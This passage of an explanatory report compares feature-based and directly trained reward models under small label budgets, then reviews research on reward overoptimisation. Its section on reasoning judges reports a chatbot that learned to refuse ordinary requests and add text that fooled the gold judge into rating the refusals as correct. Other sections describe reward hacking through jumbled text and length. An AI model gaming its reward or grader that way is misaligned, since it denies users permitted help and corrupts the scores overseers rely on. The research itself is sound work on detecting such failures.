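| Reweighting, 64 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Reweighting, 128 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| Reweighting, 256 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, all | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

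With 256 labels per source, reweighting led by 1.5 to 5.4 points, and fine-tuning made two of the judges worse. With all the labels, fine-tuning led by 1.4 to 3.5 points on the three Qwen judges. For those judges, fine-tuning therefore overtakes reweighting somewhere between 256 and roughly 2,000 labels per source, earlier than in the invented example. The researchers didn't fine-tune with any number of labels in between, so the exact point is unknown.

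Very small label sets helped some judges and hurt others. With 32 labels, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-4-Scout did slightly worse than with no labels, and Qwen3.5-27B was still slightly worse with 64. In a separate test with nine judges on three of the sources, the researchers redrew the training labels ten times and found that gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels. With the company's 100 labels, reweighting a good judge might add a point or nothing.

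Switching to a larger judge can improve results more than either method. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B adds 7.0 points and needs no labels, while reweighting the smaller judge with every available label adds 5.7 points.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because according to the appendix, fine-tuning was done separately for each source, as reweighting was, so neither method could use one dataset's labels to learn about another. RM-Bench supplies only 286 of the test pairs, so the full gain from reweighting there would add between 0.4 and 1.1 points to a judge's total. That is less than the lead at 256 labels in each case, so RM-Bench doesn't explain the result.

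However, about a third of the test labels aren't human choices. Of the 11,765 pairs, humans labeled 7,712, AI systems labeled 1,250, and a benchmark's own criteria determined the labels for the other 2,803. The fine-tuning results combine all three kinds, so they don't show where the crossing would be for human preferences alone.

The fine-tuned judges also differ from the direct reward models described earlier. They read both responses and write a verdict, and the researchers counted an unreadable verdict as an error. A reward model with a scalar head, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, always gives a score. The researchers didn't test one, and it might need fewer labels or more. They also ran each fine-tuning setting only once. Llama-4-Scout gained 1.6 points from fine-tuning on all the labels and 5.1 from reweighting on the same labels, which suggests that the fine-tuning went badly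 for that model. With a better training setup, fine-tuning might need fewer labels to catch up, as one of the *Opening LLM Judges* tests suggests.

### How AutoMetrics builds its features

*JudgeProfile* used the same 87 attributes for every task. With AutoMetrics, Ryan and colleagues instead use an LLM to write features for the task at hand. A developer supplies a description of the task and some outputs with human ratings, and the program works in four steps:

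1. It writes 17 LLM judges. Ten score a single criterion each, and five follow a longer rubric. Another has rated examples in its prompt, and the last has a prompt that an optimisation program has refined.
2. It adds the bank of 48 existing metrics and narrows the candidates to 30. Each candidate has a "metric card" describing what it measures, when to use it and where it fails. A search program compares the cards with the task description, and an LLM makes the final choice.
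3. It runs the 30 candidates on the rated outputs, fits weights by partial least squares, keeps the five candidates with the largest weights and fits again. It then drops any of its own judges that received a negative weight.
4. It writes a report giving the weights and how well each metric agrees with the ratings.

The researchers tested the program on five tasks. Two of them, simplifying sentences and answering chat requests, have existing metrics designed for them. The three without such metrics are product descriptions rated thumbs up or down, code suggestions that programmers accepted or rejected, and travel plans rated from 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's tau with human feedback, averaged over five runs. The last three rows use Qwen3-32B as the LLM.

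| Method | Simplification | Chat helpfulness | Product descriptions | Code suggestions | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| Boosted trees on existing metrics | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Small fine-tuned network | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| One LLM judge | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
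| Criteria and weights chosen by an LLM | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.353 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics has the highest average on every task, but its lead over a single LLM judge is often small. The 95% intervals for the two overlap on every task except code suggestions. With a weaker LLM, GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics fell to −0.034 on travel plans, while a single judge scored 0.199.

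Boosted trees did worse than the best single metric on all five tasks, including the ones with more data. However, the trees used the metrics from Winata and colleagues' paper, whereas the researchers picked the best single metric from the whole bank, so the result partly reflects the choice of metrics.

### Why the direct baseline is weak

The fine-tuned network is the only example of the direct route in the table, and it did poorly. With Qwen3-32B as the LLM, AutoMetrics beat it on every task. The margin was between 0.10 and 0.33 except on travel plans, where the network's results varied widely from run to run. The network was too weak a baseline to show whether direct training fails with few labels.

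The researchers used LoRA to train ModernBERT-large to predict each rating. This network has about 400 million parameters, far fewer than the networks teams now use for reward models. Training took three passes through the data in batches of 16. That comes to about nine weight updates for the 37 travel plans and about twelve for the 57 product descriptions, so the network had barely started to learn.

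The chat helpfulness data came from HelpSteer2, which has 20,324 rated responses. The network reached a tau of only 0.039. NVIDIA and others have trained strong direct reward models on the same ratings, so the labels contain enough information for the direct route to work, and something about this network or its training must have been unsuitable.

The methods also differ in whether they used labels. The trees, the network and AutoMetrics all learned from a task's training set. The single LLM judge used no ratings, and its prompt was the instructions that the human raters had followed. The row with LLM-chosen weights also used no ratings. The LLM picked three criteria for each request and decided how much each should count. On travel plans, that method came within 0.012 of AutoMetrics, so the 37 labels gave almost no measurable benefit over the best method that used none.

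### The levelling-off near 80 labels

To find out how many labels AutoMetrics needs, Ryan and colleagues fitted it on training sets of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 examples from the simplification, chat and code tasks. For chat and code, they also tried 320 and 640. Agreement with people stopped improving at around 80 examples. With fewer examples, results varied a lot from one run to the next.

The experiment included no such curve for the fine-tuned network, so it shows where the route built from existing metrics levels off, but not where the fine-tuned network overtakes it. The metric-based route leveled off at a modest tau of about 0.34 on chat helpfulness.

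*JudgeProfile*'s curves flattened later, at 128 to 256 labels, as expected with 87 weights to fit instead of five. Both results suggest that a team with a couple of hundred labels should look for better features before paying for more labels.

Much of AutoMetrics' benefit comes from having good candidate metrics to choose from. On the validation data, the researchers compared the usual five metrics with the single candidate that the first fit ranked highest. The single metric scored higher on chat helpfulness (0.393 versus 0.387) and travel plans (0.356 versus 0.329), but the five did better on simplification and product descriptions. Labels can therefore be useful for picking one good metric, even when there are too few to weight several.

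The finished combinations also passed a basic check. When an LLM deliberately made outputs worse, the combination scored the damaged version lower between 81% and 98% of the time, depending on the task. The company could run the same check by inserting errors into good summaries, without using any of its 100 labels.

### A trial as an optimisation target

Ryan and colleagues also tried using AutoMetrics to improve the airline assistant mentioned earlier. Its tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can help a simulated customer by using software tools, and automatically checks whether each task was completed. The researchers fitted AutoMetrics to the results of these checks on 25 tasks, treating the results as human ratings. They then used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a system's prompt, to improve the assistant based only on the fitted score.

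On 25 other tasks, the assistant's success rate rose from 60% to 72% after 2,000 attempts at the training tasks. It reached 68% when GEPA used the benchmark's own check as the reward. The gap between 68% and 72% is one task, and the reported margins are 11 and 6 points, so the two did about equally well. The LLM judges may have had an advantage, since they give written reasons that a prompt-rewriting program can use, while the benchmark's check only reports success or failure.

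The trial shows that a score fitted to 200 labelled transcripts can guide a modest improvement. But the labels were generated automatically and were all correct, whereas human ratings would include some errors. GEPA also changed only the assistant's prompt, so it optimized against the score much less than reinforcement learning would.

### Learning the criteria from a few labels

A team with few labels can also use them to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge to apply, without fitting weights. According to Ryan and colleagues, an earlier system called EvalGen collected a little feedback on outputs from a person, had an LLM propose criteria based on it, and let the person revise them.

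The first step of AutoMetrics does something similar automatically. In a test that isolates the value of this step, the researchers fitted weights on the validation data to either existing metrics only or newly written judges only.

| Candidates | Simplification | Chat helpfulness | Product descriptions | Code suggestions | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metrics only | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.258 |
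| Newly written judges only | 0.276 | 0.308 | 0.503 | 0.132 | 0.433 |

The new judges did much better on product descriptions and travel plans, which have few labels and no dedicated metric. Existing metrics did better on chat, where the bank includes strong reward models. The company's summaries fall between these cases, because metrics exist for news summaries but none was designed for two-sentence summaries of complaints. Writing new judges is therefore probably the better use of the company's time.

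*JudgeProfile* tests whether a judge can apply learned criteria by itself. For each judge and source, it puts the six attributes with the largest fitted weights into the judge's prompt as a rubric, and compares this with fitting weights to the same six attributes. Fitted weights scored 1.8, 2.8 and 2.6 points higher on three judges. On Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the four, both methods reached 73.3%.

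A rubric leaves the judge to weigh the criteria and resolve conflicts between them, which may be why it usually did worse. One tie isn't enough to show that stronger judges do this better, though that is plausible. All the rubrics beat the original judges, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. The researchers chose the six attributes using all the training labels, so the experiment doesn't show how good a rubric learned from 100 labels would be.

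### Trained scorers with many labels against judges with none

Other experiments compare a scorer trained on many human labels with an LLM judge not trained on the task. These comparisons don't use equal numbers of labels, but they help show what a large set of labels adds.

Gehrmann ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, he used only the hard pairs of translations from a reward-model benchmark, where human raters had given the two translations similar scores. He tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters trained on human ratings, against the two best LLMs reported for the benchmark. For translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi identified the better one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse. For English into German, CometKiwi scored 68%, GPT-4o 61% and Aya Expanse 69%.

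On translations into English, by contrast, GPT-4o did better, scoring 71% from German and 77% from Chinese, while CometKiwi scored 59% from both. Over the four directions, GPT-4o averaged 72% and CometKiwi 68%. If each direction has 100 pairs, as the whole-number scores suggest, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points. The experiment shows that a small, old metric with the right inherited labels can compete with much larger models on part of its own task, but not that it is better overall.

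The second experiment is closer to the company's problem. Gehrmann asked several LLMs whether each of 7,793 news summaries was supported by its article, giving them the same instructions as SEAHORSE's human raters. The metric trained on SEAHORSE's own labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements, while none of the LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with large reasoning budgets, exceeded 0.50.

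Those two LLMs agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while SEAHORSE's raters agreed with one another on only 73%. The LLMs may have applied a consistent standard that differed from the raters'. The trained metric had the advantage of learning the raters' standard, including any habits or mistakes they shared. The LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform closer to the metric.

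In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a more recent comparison on coding, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B as a Bradley-Terry reward model on 20,160 human choices between websites that AI systems had built. They tested it on 6,858 later choices, between newer and better websites than those in the training data. The reward model predicted 68.2% of these choices from the code alone. Gemini 3 Flash, prompted as a judge with no training on these choices, predicted 65.6%.

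The researchers then gave both scorers a recording of another AI system using each website, clicking buttons and filling in forms. The untrained judge rose 3.5 points to 69.1%, and the reward model rose to 70.2%. The judge's gain was larger than the 2.6 points that had separated it from the reward model, which was trained on 20,160 labels. A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did not improve measurably with the recordings. People had chosen between the websites after using them, and code alone gave the scorers much less information.

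Chi and colleagues didn't fit weights to the judge's ratings, so their experiment doesn't compare the two routes directly. It does suggest that if the company's staff look at a customer's order history when they choose between summaries, the judge or reward model should have it too, because no number of labels would fully make up for leaving it out.

These results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, who compared Skywork-Reward-V2 with a panel of LLM judges and found that the trained model did better mainly where the answer depended on people's preferences.

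### What the features cost to run

The feature route needs fewer labels but usually more computation every time the company scores a summary. *JudgeProfile* compares two responses by asking an LLM 87 attribute questions, once with the responses in each order, for a total of 174 calls. Collecting the features for the whole study took 182.7 million calls.

Suppose a call costs a tenth of a cent. Computing the features for the company's 100 labelled pairs would take 17,400 calls and cost $17.40, probably less than the staff time spent on the labels. The larger expense would come later, when the company picks the best of eight summaries for each complaint. A knockout would take seven comparisons, or 1,218 calls, and cost $1.22 per complaint. With only six attributes, it would take 84 calls and cost about 8 cents.

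Another difficulty is that the attribute answers show which of two responses has more of a quality, without scoring either one on its own. The fitted model is therefore not quite a reward model in the sense used here. To use it for reinforcement learning, a developer would have to compare every new response with a fixed reference response, or ask the judge for ratings instead.

AutoMetrics scores each response, so evaluating eight summaries with five LLM judges takes 40 calls, or 4 cents at the same price. If it also selects existing metrics, the cost depends on which ones. The largest reward model in the bank has 70 billion parameters and needs about 130 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than many single cards have, while one with 3 billion parameters needs 6 gigabytes.

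The cost of a direct reward model is mostly fixed, while the cost of LLM judges grows with the number of complaints. At 4 cents per complaint, judging 1,000 complaints a day would cost about $14,600 a year, which could pay for a lot of labels. Judging 10 a day would cost $146 a year, too little to justify training a network.

Chi and colleagues' method takes even more computation to run. In the fullest version, an AI system takes 30 actions on each website and calls a model before every action, so preparing one pair of websites takes 60 calls. They also tried planning all the actions in one call and choosing them at random with no calls, and even the random actions gave the judge some useful information.

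Features also need maintenance. Ryan and colleagues found that judges written for one LLM did worse when run with another. If the provider withdraws a model or the company wants to use a better one, the company should generate the judges again and refit the weights. To do this, it would need to keep its 100 labels and check that they still describe the summaries its current system produces. A direct reward model on the company's own hardware doesn't depend on a provider in this way, although it can also become outdated as the summaries change.

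The table sets out the comparisons by the number of human or other reference labels involved.

| Labels | Comparison | Which did better | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 to 57 | AutoMetrics against a small fine-tuned network | AutoMetrics, with the stronger LLM | The network had only about 9 to 12 training updates |
| 32 per source | Reweighted attributes against the original judge | Reweighting on two judges, the original on two | No fine-tuned model at this size |
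| 256 per source | Reweighted attributes against a fine-tuned judge | Reweighting on all four judges | One fine-tuning run each, and no Bradley-Terry model |
| About 2,100 per source | Reweighted attributes against a fine-tuned judge | Fine-tuning on three of four judges | About a third of test labels aren't human |
| 20,160 | Bradley-Terry model against an untrained judge | Bradley-Terry model, by 1.1 to 2.6 points | No weights fitted to the judge's ratings |
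| Dataset of over 100,000 | Trained summary metric against untrained judges | Trained metric | It learned from the same raters' standard |

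## How each kind of reward model holds up when a system is optimised against it

The comparisons at equal numbers of labels mostly measured accuracy on pairs of responses collected in advance. The company will instead use its reward model to pick the highest-scoring of eight summaries (best-of-n selection with n = 8).

Suppose the reward model is reliable except on 2% of summaries, which it scores far too highly. About 4% of random pairs contain one of these, so the fault lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, too little for the company to detect with 100 labels. But when the highest-scoring summary is chosen from a group, an overrated one will be chosen if the group contains any. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%, with eight summaries and 87% with 100. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it makes high-scoring kinds of response more common, so the system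 may end up writing overrated summaries nearly every time.

Overoptimisation happens when pushing the score higher makes the responses worse by the standard the score was meant to track. Test accuracy doesn't show when that begins. While a system is being trained, the reward model scores only that system's outputs, which can differ a lot from the pairs in a benchmark (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025). *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relation in a simulated setting between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the system trained against it, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different systems.

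In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used votes from real users to compare chatbots trained with different reward models. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each picked a preferred and a rejected response from every set of 16, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each model's picks. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 38 points above the original Llama, which corresponds to beating it about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original.

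Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse systems. Accuracy on 16,038 earlier choices by Chatbot Arena users was the best predictor of system quality, especially when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weaker categories of prompt. The correlation then reached 0.80, though with only nine models the true value could lie between about 0.3 and 0.95. Test accuracy seems to be informative when the test labels come from the people the system will serve, but a good average can still hide a weakness that training will exploit.

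### The experiment with a gold reward model

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring quality at many levels of optimisation would have taken too many human labels, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained on the human rankings for InstructGPT. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

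They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, which gives 1.2 for the best of 8, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

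reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger β makes the decline come sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

With invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain in gold score is 0.64 at n = 8, peaks at 0.80 near n = 150, and falls to 0.53 by n = 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising. The company would get four-fifths of the maximum gain with its eight summaries, and eight is well below the n at which the gain peaks.

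The threshold of about 2,000 comparisons mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. Below it, optimising against proxies of any size barely raised the gold score. Four passes through the same data didn't help, but four times as much data did. Beyond 2,000, extra labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Larger proxies improved faster with more labels but crossed the threshold at nearly the same number, though Gao and colleagues note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted the last finding.

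If the threshold applied to the company, a direct reward model trained on 100 labels would be useless but fairly harmless, because picking the best of eight with it would be close to picking at random. The proxies were GPT-3 models, and the threshold may be lower for current networks.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from noise. If a proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, then selecting a response whose score is 2 points above average improves true quality by an average of

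2 × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

With a noise variance one quarter as large as the quality variance, that is 1.6 points. Noise of this kind wastes some of the optimisation, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better at every length in the labelled data but stop being better at lengths no labeller saw.

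Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the system close to its starting point. In this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that their systems were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their formulas might fail for systems that can.

### How far more labels raise the peak

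Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score.

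For the smallest proxy, √(log M), where M is the number of labels, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, while a straight line in M accounted for only 57.1%. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain, but peak scores clearly grow slowly as labels are added. Going from 600 to 6,000 labels raises √(log M) by 0.42, and the next two tenfold increases raise it by 0.37 and 0.33. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

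Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain,

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. Best-of-n selection uses about log n − 1 nats when n is large, so ten times as many labels would justify about ten times as many candidates. The company can't work out from this whether eight candidates are too many for 100 labels, because nobody knows p for complaint summaries.

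The proof also assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a label gives no information about unlabelled responses. A feature-based reward model assumes the opposite, since a weight on clarity learned from one complaint applies to all complaints. Aouad and colleagues tested only direct reward models, and their smallest training set covered just two prompts, with 300 comparisons each. Their curve is therefore a guide only to direct reward models.

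Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a system directly on preference pairs. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, with GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score.

### Accidental cues in direct reward models

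A direct reward model can learn anything that separates chosen responses from rejected ones, whether or not people cared about it. If the longer summary won in 65 of the company's 100 labels, a network could reach 65% accuracy by using length alone, and the labels might not include a summary long enough to correct this. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised systems in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The work on direct alignment found that smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

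Gehrmann lists other cues that researchers have found in reward models and LLM judges, including a confident tone, polished style and agreement with the user's beliefs. More labels help the network distinguish these cues from quality if they cover poor responses that have the cue or good ones that lack it. They don't help when labellers rely on the cue themselves, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers apparently did when they rewarded copied sentences.

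### Known exploits in metric features

A feature-based reward model has too few weights to pick up many accidental patterns. Its failures come from its features, as they did in early attempts to use word-overlap metrics as rewards.

Suppose a staff member's reference summary is "The customer wants a refund for a broken kettle that arrived late." A metric that counts matching single words would give full marks to "customer refund kettle broken late arrived wants the a for that a", which contains all twelve. "The kettle arrived late and does not work, and the buyer is asking for their money back" matches only five. The count is a fair sign of relevant content when competent people write the summaries, because they don't write jumbled ones. Reinforcement learning can push a system towards jumbled text if that text scores well, which is how the early systems came to score highly with text that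 wasn't fluent.

Such a gap can remain after weights are fitted to human labels. If every summary in the company's 100 labels is fluent, a fluency feature hardly varies, so the regression may give it little weight. Word overlap does vary and may get a large weight. The fitted model could predict the staff's choices well but still reward jumbled text once a system started to produce it. The same problem affects any quality that has no feature. For example, if curt summaries score slightly higher on clarity and no feature measures courtesy, optimisation will make the summaries ruder.

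### Compositional preference models

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) make the best-known argument that a few named features resist exploitation. They prompted an LLM to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, level of detail, readability, bias and attention to the user's context. They added response length as a fourteenth feature and combined the scores with a penalised logistic regression on score differences.

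They built one version with GPT-3.5 as the rater and another with Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a direct reward model from the same Flan-T5-XL. They took 20,000 preference examples from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (replies to questions posted online). A smaller Flan-T5 model wrote up to 256 responses to each of 100 test prompts, and they applied best-of-n selection to these. They tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to n = 16 because of its cost.

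**Agreement between models fitted on different data.** The researchers split the preference data into two halves of 10,000 examples and fitted reward model A on one and reward model B on the other. They used A to select the best of n responses and scored those responses with B. If A had learned patterns found only in its half of the data, B would score the selected responses lower than A did, and the gap would grow with n. The gap was much smaller for the compositional models than for the direct ones. When the researchers varied the training data from 100 to 10,000 examples, the compositional models gave consistent results once they had more than about 500 examples. The direct models agreed poorly, especially when trained on little data.

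Two compositional models use the same features with different weights. If the LLM overrates confident nonsense, both models will overrate it and still agree. The test therefore shows that a few hundred labels can determine 14 weights, as expected from the d/(2n) rule, but not that the resulting scores are right.

To test for overoptimisation, Go and colleagues followed Gao's design. They used existing reward models, trained on larger datasets, as gold models to label the data. They calculated the rank correlation between average proxy and gold scores as n increased. A value of 1 means the gold score rose every time the proxy score did. The table also shows how often Claude 2, acting in place of human evaluators, preferred the best of 16 responses to a random one.

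| Reward model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Direct, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The fair comparison is between the two Flan-T5 rows, because both used the same network and were optimised over the same range. On SHP, the direct model's gold score was almost unrelated to its rising proxy score, while the compositional model's gold score mostly kept rising. The GPT-3.5 correlations look even better, but they only cover optimisation up to n = 16, before overoptimisation has much chance to appear. The difference in win rate on SHP is smaller than its margin of error.

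It's less clear that combining features produced the advantage. Ranking responses by helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 70.7% on HH-RLHF, far above the direct model's 58.8%. Six features gave 75.4% and all 14 gave 74.2%, so most of the gain came from asking an LLM instead of training a network on the labels. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset may have been too small for the direct model. A reward model trained on much more data won 82.9% of the time on the same test.

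The weights also show where stronger optimisation might cause trouble. In the Flan-T5 version, "easy to understand" has a weight of 0.124 and "readability" a weight of −0.120. The two nearly cancel on ordinary responses, but a heavily optimised system could raise its reward by writing text that rates higher on the first than on the second. A developer who notices this can merge the two features. Go and colleagues also tracked each feature's average as n grew and found that detail and attention to context rose faster than readability.

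### LLM judges under reinforcement learning

Best-of-256 selection applies about 4.5 nats of optimisation pressure and leaves the underlying system unchanged. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied far more. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained chatbots against those judges for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. One direct scorer also received a rubric the gold judge had written for each request.

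| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge on test data | Chatbots according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Overoptimised |
| 14B, score only, with rubric | 89.7 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Overoptimised |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept improving |

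Each judge's agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) would not have predicted the results of training. The judge with a rubric agreed most closely with the gold judge, yet chatbots trained against it still came to score well with it and poorly with the gold judge. A KL penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation here either.

The successes were worse than they looked. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama chatbot trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that led the gold judge to treat the refusals as correct. It also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions several times did not solve the problem. The chatbot's behaviour is the active manipulation that Gao and colleagues had expected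 from stronger systems.

The result also shows that experiments with a gold model, including those by Gao, Aouad and Go and their colleagues, can detect differences between a proxy and the gold model. They can't detect a weakness that both share, though a person would have noticed the refusals immediately.

Even with a rubric, the judge in the study gave one overall score. The study therefore did not test a weighted combination of features, and its result doesn't refute Go and colleagues. It does narrow their claim, because having few weights protects against errors in the weights, while these chatbots exploited errors in the judge. If the same LLM rates all 13 qualities, text that makes it misjudge one may make it misjudge the others. Naming the qualities for the LLM may do little to prevent this, since Gehrmann cites two studies in which more detailed instructions hardly changed how well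 LLM judges performed.

Mu and colleagues' safety rules are the best evidence that feature-based reward models can hold up under optimisation, because human evaluators checked the chatbot after reinforcement learning and found that it behaved well. But those rules covered a narrow set of behaviours, and a direct reward model supplied the rest of the score. Ryan and colleagues' airline assistant also improved, but it was optimised by rewriting prompts, which puts much less pressure on the reward model. The evidence favours feature-based reward models for selecting among a handful of responses when there are a few hundred labels to train on. Nobody has shown that they are harder to exploit in long training runs than a direct reward model trained on plenty of data.

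### Fresh labels during training

The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to stop, collect labels on the system's current outputs, and update the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues derive what this should achieve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the rounds add βd log k. Two rounds add 0.69βd, four add 1.39βd, and eight add 2.08βd. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same, which means that every new reward model must be as good on the current outputs as the first was on the original ones. If each round needs the same number of new labels, the cost grows in proportion to k while the benefit grows only with its logarithm. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it can't hold for very large k.

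Combining existing metrics should need fewer labels per round than training a reward model directly. If a direct model needed 2,000 labels each time, four rounds would take 8,000, while a combination needing 100 to 250 would take 400 to 1,000. Both totals are probably too high because earlier labels keep some of their value, but the direct model's total is 8 to 20 times the other. Computation adds little to the cost. At the price per call assumed earlier, five LLM judges could rate both summaries in 100 new pairs for $1.

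However, refitting can only change the weights. If the summariser has learned to mislead the judge that rates accuracy, new labels will lower the weight on accuracy, and the company will lose its main protection against false summaries. The company needs to repair the judge or add a new feature, which it can then compute for all its old pairs and reuse their labels. A direct reward model can learn from new labels to reject the misleading summaries even if nobody has worked out what is wrong with them, but it may need many examples.

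Some of the new labels should compare the current system with an earlier version, to show whether people's opinion is still rising with the score. If people prefer the older version in 21 or more of 30 comparisons on different complaints, the result is statistically significant at the 5% level and a good reason to stop optimising. Reading the highest-scoring outputs takes even less work. If a trick appears in 10% of them, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing it.

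As long as the company only picks the best of eight summaries, its summariser doesn't change and its labels stay relevant, so one such check may be enough. If it starts to train the summariser on the scores, it should repeat the check after every round. At 30 labels per check, a budget of 100 labels would cover three rounds.

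## Whether ensembling reduces the human data needed

A company with only 100 labels might hope to compensate by using several scorers at once. "Ensembling" can mean four practices, which have different effects on the number of labels needed.

| Practice | Labels it uses | Effect on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging existing scorers | None | Needs no labels, but can do badly when some scorers are much worse than others |
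| Weighting existing scorers with labels | Dozens to thousands | Makes good use of inherited labels, but can do worse than averaging when there are too few task labels |
| Weighting existing scorers by how often they agree | Few or none | Replaces most of the labels when answers are right or wrong, but the main tests don't cover taste |
| Averaging reward models trained on the same labels | The full training set | Makes scores steadier but adds no information about what people prefer |

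Disagreement among scorers can also save labels indirectly, by showing which pairs are worth sending to a person.

### Averaging and fitted weights

Suppose three judges each pick the better of two summaries 70% of the time and make unrelated errors. Their majority vote is right 78% of the time, and with nine such judges it is right 90% of the time. Real judges share some of their errors, so the gain is smaller. Weak judges can also outvote a good one. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 75% of the time. This is probably why a plain average did so much worse than the best single metric on the news summaries in MetaMetrics.

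Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of weighting against averaging in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, first released in 2025. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 100 responses to each question in several maths, science and general knowledge benchmarks, then used 33 reward models and LLM judges to pick one response per question. The scorers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so there was a lot to gain from weighting them.

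With weights fitted to all the labels, the combination picked a correct response more often than a plain average did, by a mean of 7.8 points and a maximum of 11.2. The labels included those for the test questions, so these gains are the most that weighting could achieve, and a team fitting weights to separate labels should expect less.

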